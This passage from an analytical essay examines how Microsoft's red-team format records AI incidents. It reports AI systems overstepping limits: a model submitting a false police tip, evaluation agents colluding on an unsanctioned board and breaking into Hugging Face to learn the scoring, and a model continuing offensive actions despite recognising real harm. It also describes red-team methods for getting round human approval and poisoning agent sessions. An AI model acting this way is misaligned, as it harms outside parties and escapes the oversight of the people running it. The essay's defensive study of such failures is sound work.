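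Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups behaviours into four categories, and the tip belongs to the one for submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company explains most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't look like persistence, since no restriction blocked the model. The Weakness field can record this difference, which would be lost if every incident were labelled persistence.

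The Actor row is hard to fill in. The employees who set the task meant no harm, so they could be listed as a benign Actor. But they didn't ask for a false tip, and they weren't watching closely, since the police heard about it from Anthropic in October. Naming them, like naming the average user in case study 4, would record who was present but explain very little. Leaving the row blank is more accurate, but then a reader can't tell whether the harm had no human author or the tester forgot to fill it in.

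### The agent as System and as Actor

The other incident from July 2026 was much more serious. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

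There are two ways to record this, depending on where the agents go.

| Part | Agents as part of the System | Agents as the Actor |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI's agents and the environment meant to contain them | Hugging Face's platform |
| Actor | The staff who ran the evaluation, with benign intent | About 700 agents, with intent that is hard to classify |
| Tactics and techniques | None by a person | The steps of the break-in, which MITRE's labels could describe |
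| Weakness | Isolation that did not hold, and agents willing to attack an outside company | The flaws that let the agents in |
| Impact | An outside company suffers a break-in | The same |

There are good reasons to treat the agent as part of the System, which covers the whole application, including an agent's model, tools and memory. Microsoft takes this view in its threat modelling guidance, which describes agents' tools and memory as an expansion of the system that lets failures compound across components. Microsoft advises teams to find out which tools the system can call, whether it acts autonomously and where a human must approve its actions. Any unsatisfactory answer could go in the Weakness field. This reading also keeps attention on the company that built the agent and can change it.

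It records a long series of choices by the agent in the Procedure, as if they were just the way the product runs. It also does little for Hugging Face, whose defenders were dealing with an intruder. Whether the intruder was a person made no practical difference to them at first, and an ordinary record with a hostile Actor would have described the attack quite well.

But calling the agent an Actor raises two problems. The definition of Actor excludes agents, because an agent isn't a person and a red team can run one instead of imitating it, but that would be easy to reword. Intent is the harder problem, because the format offers only "adversarial" and "benign".

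Some earlier incidents at Anthropic show why neither word fits. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models including Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later concluded that the models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given, and that in some cases they had tried to stop the task. They did not try to hide what they had done. These findings suggest a benign actor, but when the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, which an innocent user would not do. "Reckless" would be closer, but the format does not include that option.

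The choice between the two readings should depend on whose defences the record is about. If a team is testing an agent, the agent belongs in the System, even when it does something unexpected. If the agent attacks something else, the target's owner should record the agent as the Actor. The two records of the Hugging Face break-in are then both correct, and useful to different people. In a product with several agents, one agent could be the Actor in a test of another.

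Microsoft's security business has moved towards treating agents as something like Actors. In October 2026 it began telling customers to regard agents as insiders, a word that security teams normally use for people who already have legitimate access (Abdo, 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*). Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft Security, argued that companies implicitly trust the agents they deploy, even though these often have overly broad permissions. According to Cornelißen (2026, *Microsoft*), Gallot does not consider the models malicious. Their training rewards them for reaching goals, which can lead them to game the measure of success, and they don't know the rules of the company using them.

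The recommended controls apply regardless of intent. Companies should grant an agent access for each task and tighten it as the agent's risk rises, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*. Firoz (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses*, adds that Microsoft also wants continuous monitoring because agents may work together in unexpected ways. Narrow permissions limit the damage whether an agent is hijacked, reckless or confused, but they also limit the work it can do. Permission to read web pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip, along with many of the example tasks that the model was supposed to perform.

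This advice is for companies that deploy agents, and it doesn't change the red team's definitions. Still, Microsoft now has one document in which agents expand the system and another in which they are insiders, and a tester could reasonably cite either.

### Recording the cause, and doing without an Actor

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from other people's frameworks, deals with agents more simply. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) classifies the cause of each risk by whether it was a human or an AI system, whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each of these three classifications has an "other" option for unclear cases. Of the 777 risks in the first version, the researchers attributed 51% to AI systems and 34% to humans.

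The Hugging Face break-in counts as AI and intentional, at least if the agents expected to get in, which no combination of Microsoft's Actor and intent can express. The gender bias in case study 4 would be AI and unintentional. That seems more accurate than listing an average user as the Actor, since the user didn't cause the bias. The comparison suggests that Microsoft's Actor field combines who was using the product with who or what caused the harm. These are the same when the user is a scammer, but they differ in the case of the false tip.

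The repository couldn't replace the ontology, since it classifies risks in general and doesn't cover the procedure or the weakness in a particular product. But a tester could easily borrow its first two questions. The false tip would be classified as caused by the AI and probably unintentional, because the model apparently treated the form as one more exercise. The question about timing is less helpful, because the model was already on the market but the incident happened in an internal test.

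System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, needs no Actor. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automated, that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too early or too late. They then work out what could cause each of these errors. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and another safety engineering method to text-to-image products at three stages: preparing the data, combining the image model with other models, and use. They found social and ethical hazards as well as functional ones, many of them in the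 interactions between models, users and development teams. In the case of the false tip, an analyst using STPA would treat "submit the form" as a command that the model gave when it shouldn't have, and then ask why nothing between the model and the police website checked it. The analyst could ask that before any incident, and without deciding whether the model meant harm.

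## What the format leaves out about frequency, cause and severity

A record can show who or what caused a failure and still leave a product team unsure how much to worry about it. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a prompt gets a harmful response from a model, it is usually unclear how likely that prompt or a similar one is to do so again, why it worked, and whether the response really counts as harm. By contrast, they say, testers can usually reproduce ordinary security flaws, explain them and judge their severity without much trouble. The ontology uses the same fields for both kinds of problem. Its Weakness field covers the cause, but no field covers the likelihood of a repeat or the standard used to judge the harm.

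### How often the failure happens

Generative models work partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response on one try and a harmless one on the next. The testers in case study 4 therefore sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times, but the paper gives no counts, only four images that it calls representative. It doesn't report how the chatbot in case study 3 answered the distressed users. That case study's Impact entry, "Possible adverse impacts", may describe what the testers were looking for rather than what they found.

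Suppose a tester sends the same prompt to two chatbots 50 times each, and the first gives one harmful answer while the second gives 40. The two records would look the same, although the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of harmful answers are about 0.05% to 11% for the first chatbot and 66% to 90% for the second. A product team might add a filter to the first and delay the release of the second.

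A clean result also proves little. If the true failure rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of 50 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%, so 50 clean tries rule out only rates above 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. A failure with a true rate of 1% would not show up in 50 tries about 60% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes 299 clean tries, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

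All of this applies to a single prompt. Fifty pictures of a secretary and a boss are little evidence of how the generator would draw a nurse and a surgeon, so a team with a limited budget may learn more by running many prompts a few times each.

How much the rate matters also depends on the Actor. For ordinary users, the rate is roughly the share of such conversations that go wrong. A hostile user can keep trying, so an attack that works once in 50 attempts has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100, unless the service blocks the account first. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that, for any output a language model has some chance of producing, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. If so, knowing that someone can jailbreak a model is not very informative. They argue that defenders should try to make an attack take more effort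 than it is worth to the attacker. The useful measure of a jailbreak would then be the attempts, hours or skill it requires. The format has no field for that either, although a reader can guess some of it from the Procedure.

The team could reply that it measures frequency separately, with its PyRIT tool. PyRIT combines sets of prompts, converters that disguise them, automated attack strategies and scorers that rate the responses. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, large-scale testing of this kind helps a red team estimate how likely a failure is.

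I expect this to work well for hate speech or sexual content, which the red team says language models can judge reliably enough. The team trusts models less in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and uses human experts there. Case study 3 also calls for an expert, and paying one to read 299 conversations would be expensive.

A rate that stays in PyRIT's output also doesn't help someone who receives only the record. The simplest remedy is to end the Procedure with the rate, such as "12 of 50 tries", and the model version and settings. Rates also go out of date. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the CWE entry on prompt injection, recommends that developers run the same test several times, and again whenever the model or its weights change.

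### Whether the Weakness entry explains anything

The Weakness in case study 5 is CWE-918, server-side request forgery. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026) defines it as a server failing to make sure that its requests go where they should. This describes a mechanism, so an engineer who reads it knows what to look for and roughly what check to add. The label doesn't record that the flaw came from an outdated copy of FFmpeg, and updating FFmpeg was half of the repair.

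The other case studies list "insufficient safety training" (twice), "improper safety training" and "model bias". Almost any harmful response could be blamed on insufficient safety training, since more of the right training would presumably have prevented it. The label would fit case study 1 if the training had no examples with text in images, if it had some but the model learned little from them, or if later fine-tuning undid what the model had learned. Each would need a different fix. "Model bias" is even less helpful because it nearly repeats the Impact. The bias could come from the training pictures, their captions, or software that rewrites the user's prompt before the generator receives it.

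A tester who sees a model behave badly can't assume a matching gap in its training, because a gap in training doesn't always produce a gap in behaviour. Microsoft did the post-training of its Phi-3.5 language models, which includes safety training, only in English. Yet the red team found in its tests that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. For case study 1, the natural guess is that the safety training covered typed requests but not text in pictures. This would be a better entry than "insufficient safety training" because someone with access to the training data could check it, though it would remain a guess until they did.

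The vague labels have some merit because they direct the finding to the people who train the model, rather than those who build the application around it. A team can also sometimes repair a model without knowing why a prompt worked. For example, Microsoft used "break-fix cycles", meaning repeated rounds of red teaming and mitigation, to make the Phi-3 models harder to break. But the evidence that a repair worked is that failures have become rarer, and the format doesn't record how often they occur.

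The CWE may have offered the team better labels. MITRE published CWE-1426 in July 2024 and CWE-1427 that November, both before the paper came out. Its 2026 list has four weaknesses specific to AI, plus 13 ordinary software weaknesses that often turn up in AI products, including CWE-918. The table compares the four AI-specific weaknesses with the findings discussed so far.

| CWE entry | What is wrong with the product | Fit |
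|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, adversarial input perturbations | A recognition system mistakes altered input for something else | None. In case study 1 the model read the text in the image correctly |
| CWE-1426, validation of generative AI output | The product doesn't properly check the model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | Case studies 1 to 3, loosely |
| CWE-1427, input used for prompting | The model can't tell outside input from the developer's instructions because of how the product builds its prompts | The email copilot, closely. Case study 1, poorly |
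| CWE-1434, inference parameters | Settings such as temperature, which controls randomness, make bad outputs too frequent | None, on the published evidence |

CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, has the widest reach, but MITRE discourages analysts from applying it to real vulnerabilities because the entry may change and people often misread it. MITRE tells analysts to look for a more familiar root cause first. One candidate is CWE-94, code injection, for products that feed a model's output straight into something that runs code. CWE-94 would fit the operation in which Microsoft's testers got an application to write a script and then used the script to extract private data.

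Case study 4 defeats CWE-1426 for another reason, since a checker that looks at one picture at a time would miss the bias.

CWE-1427 nearly matches the Weakness in the email copilot example. But MITRE warns that the root cause may be a different weakness when the core problem is a jailbreak or a prompt built from untrustworthy third-party content, so an analyst would have to examine the copilot closely too. The record of case study 1 includes no developer instructions for the image to override.

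The definition of CWE-1434 at least includes frequency, since it requires "an unacceptably high rate" of bad outputs. In the example from MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters*, raising a coding assistant's temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes it more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker could then publish a malicious package under one of the invented names. MITRE doesn't say what rate is unacceptable, and as of September 2025 it had found no clear example among recorded vulnerabilities.

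Analysts don't seem to use the two better-known entries much. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a Luxembourg vulnerability database, listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in November 2026. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three under CWE-1426.

So the team probably couldn't have done much better with the CWE in its first four case studies. MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses underlying them. It does separate a weakness from the stage of development at which the weakness enters a product, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced stages specific to AI in October. CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 now lists training as one of them. In these terms, "insufficient safety training" describes when something went wrong more than what is wrong.

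NVIDIA doubts that there is usually a discrete flaw to find. It argues that most attacks on models exploit general properties of machine learning, which nobody can fix in one model the way they would fix a bug. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible for many attacks, and where it holds, there is no flaw to enter in the Weakness field. I don't think it holds for case study 1, because that model usually refused the same kind of request when it was typed, so it could clearly have done better.

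### Harm, severity and the people affected

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, judging whether a response is harmful takes a detailed policy that covers many scenarios, because this kind of harm can be highly subjective. The Impact field contains the judgement but not the policy used to reach it.

This matters more for some findings than others. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) separate "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what is harmful, from "consentive" ones, which they consider unacceptable in any context. Hate speech is dissentive and a leak of private data is consentive. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They acknowledge that the two lie on a spectrum. Some of their examples are debatable. For instance, they count phishing material as consentive, but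 companies send fake phishing emails to train their own staff.

Still, the distinction shows where an Impact entry needs support. "Theft of private data" is clear enough by itself, but "Content that may exacerbate gender-based stereotypes" is unclear until the reader knows what the testers compared the pictures with. They might have expected half of the bosses to be women, or the same share as in real offices, and one set of 50 pictures could meet one standard and fail the other.

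Microsoft rates the severity of AI vulnerabilities in a classification separate from the ontology. These are the ratings for prompt injection in the November 2024 version of its *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*.

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on their behalf, with no interaction by the user | Critical |
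| The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the model's output | No rating; a "content-related issue" |

Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its responsible AI principles. It also considers how easy an attack is. The email copilot attack would probably be rated Important if the link stole data, because the victim has to click on it. The image jailbreak would be a content-related issue. The chatbot's handling of distress involves no attacker, so only the separate assessment could apply.

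Security and safety findings therefore share a format but have no common scale of severity. That may be reasonable, since there is no obvious unit for comparing a leaked document with bad advice to a suicidal person. But a product team with one budget has to compare them anyway, with little help from the records.

The classification also depends on facts that have no field in the ontology, including how much the victim has to do and who the victim is. Microsoft rates a poisoned model Critical if it makes decisions that affect other users or shows them its content, but Low if it affects only the attacker. Case study 5's Impact, "Unauthorized privilege escalation", is too vague to rate by these criteria. The draft guidelines for testing chatbots with distressed users separate potential harms by severity, but the record for case study 3 doesn't include a severity level.

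Severity ratings change, which is a good argument for keeping them out of the record. In the 2024 classification, getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions was "Not in scope". In June 2026, Microsoft's red team reported that many of its highest-impact attacks on agents had depended on first extracting details of the system's design or abilities, often just by asking. A rating recorded in 2024 would now be out of date. It seems better to record who could be hurt, what they would have to do and how often the failure happens, and leave the rating to others.

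### Failures that build up over several steps

In the same June 2026 findings, the failure that the team exploited most consistently over a year of testing agents was getting round human approval. The testers sometimes wore people down with repeated requests, and sometimes used a chain of actions in which no single step clearly needed a review but the combined result did. They also found that misleading information introduced early in a session could bias an agent's later decisions. Because neither that input nor any later step looked clearly abnormal by itself, a defender would have to analyse behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems couldn't do.

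An agent that handles a company's invoices might read a message saying that a supplier has changed banks, later update the supplier's details, and later still prepare a payment. If a clerk approves each step because each looks routine, the money goes to a thief.

A tester can partly capture this in one Weakness entry, "Nothing checks the session as a whole," which is accurate and suggests a repair. The ontology also allows the tester to list three Weaknesses: the agent trusts the message, the agent can edit bank details, and the clerk sees each step in isolation. But a plain list doesn't show whether each weakness allows an attack on its own, so that all three need fixing, or whether the attack depends on all three, so that fixing any one would stop it.

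The CWE calls several weaknesses that an attacker has to reach one after another a "chain", and several that all have to be present at once a "composite". MITRE gives a real example of a chain in which prompt injection (CWE-1427) let an attacker make a service fetch data from any address (CWE-918). Microsoft's testers could borrow these terms, or number the Weaknesses to match the steps in the Procedure.

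Case study 3 may involve a similar build-up without an attacker. Each of a chatbot's replies to a grieving person might be acceptable on its own, but twenty in a row agreeing that things are hopeless could leave the person feeling worse. There may be no single faulty step to number, so the Weakness would have to describe the whole conversation.

### What critics of red teaming want to know

Feffer and colleagues also examined six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's own on Bing Chat. The goals were often vague. Crowdworkers with limited time tended to test risks where harmful output was easy to get, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and it was often unclear whether developers had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is from 2024 and covers only what companies disclosed.

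A shared format can keep goals from being vague by requiring the team to name a System, an Actor and an Impact before it starts. Requiring a Mitigation field too, with a later entry on whether the mitigation worked, would help with follow-up.

Feffer and colleagues mostly want information about the exercise, whereas Microsoft's format describes a finding. At a minimum, they want reports to cover the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, the mitigation steps that followed, and any other evaluations of the same product. Of these, the ontology has a place only for mitigation. It also produces a record only when the team finds a problem, so a team that sends 50 prompts and finds nothing files no record. A reader with a hundred records can't tell which risks the testers checked without finding a problem and which they never checked. Each operation would need a cover sheet listing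 the team's time and expertise and the combinations of System, Actor and Impact it tried, including those that turned up nothing.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that organisations share findings about flaws in AI systems through standard reports. As *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes the proposal, a coordination centre would use tags to send each report to whoever needs it. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". Microsoft's published records would be hard to route this way. "State-of-the-art LLM" doesn't identify a product, though the internal version presumably does. The Impact entries are also free text. A fixed list of impacts would solve that, and testers could keep the free text beside it.

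*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* mainly criticises testers for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the people and organisations around them. Microsoft's format is not especially open to this criticism, since its System can be a whole application. But the paper also recommends that red teams start before anything is built, by asking whether a problem needs AI, and that they consider slow effects such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce. Before anything is built, there is no System to record, and the slow effects may have no Procedure that a tester could repeat in a week.

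Some problems have little to do with how findings are recorded. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied ended in a decision not to release the model. They suspect that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending against a release, while outside teams that might do so often have no power to block it.
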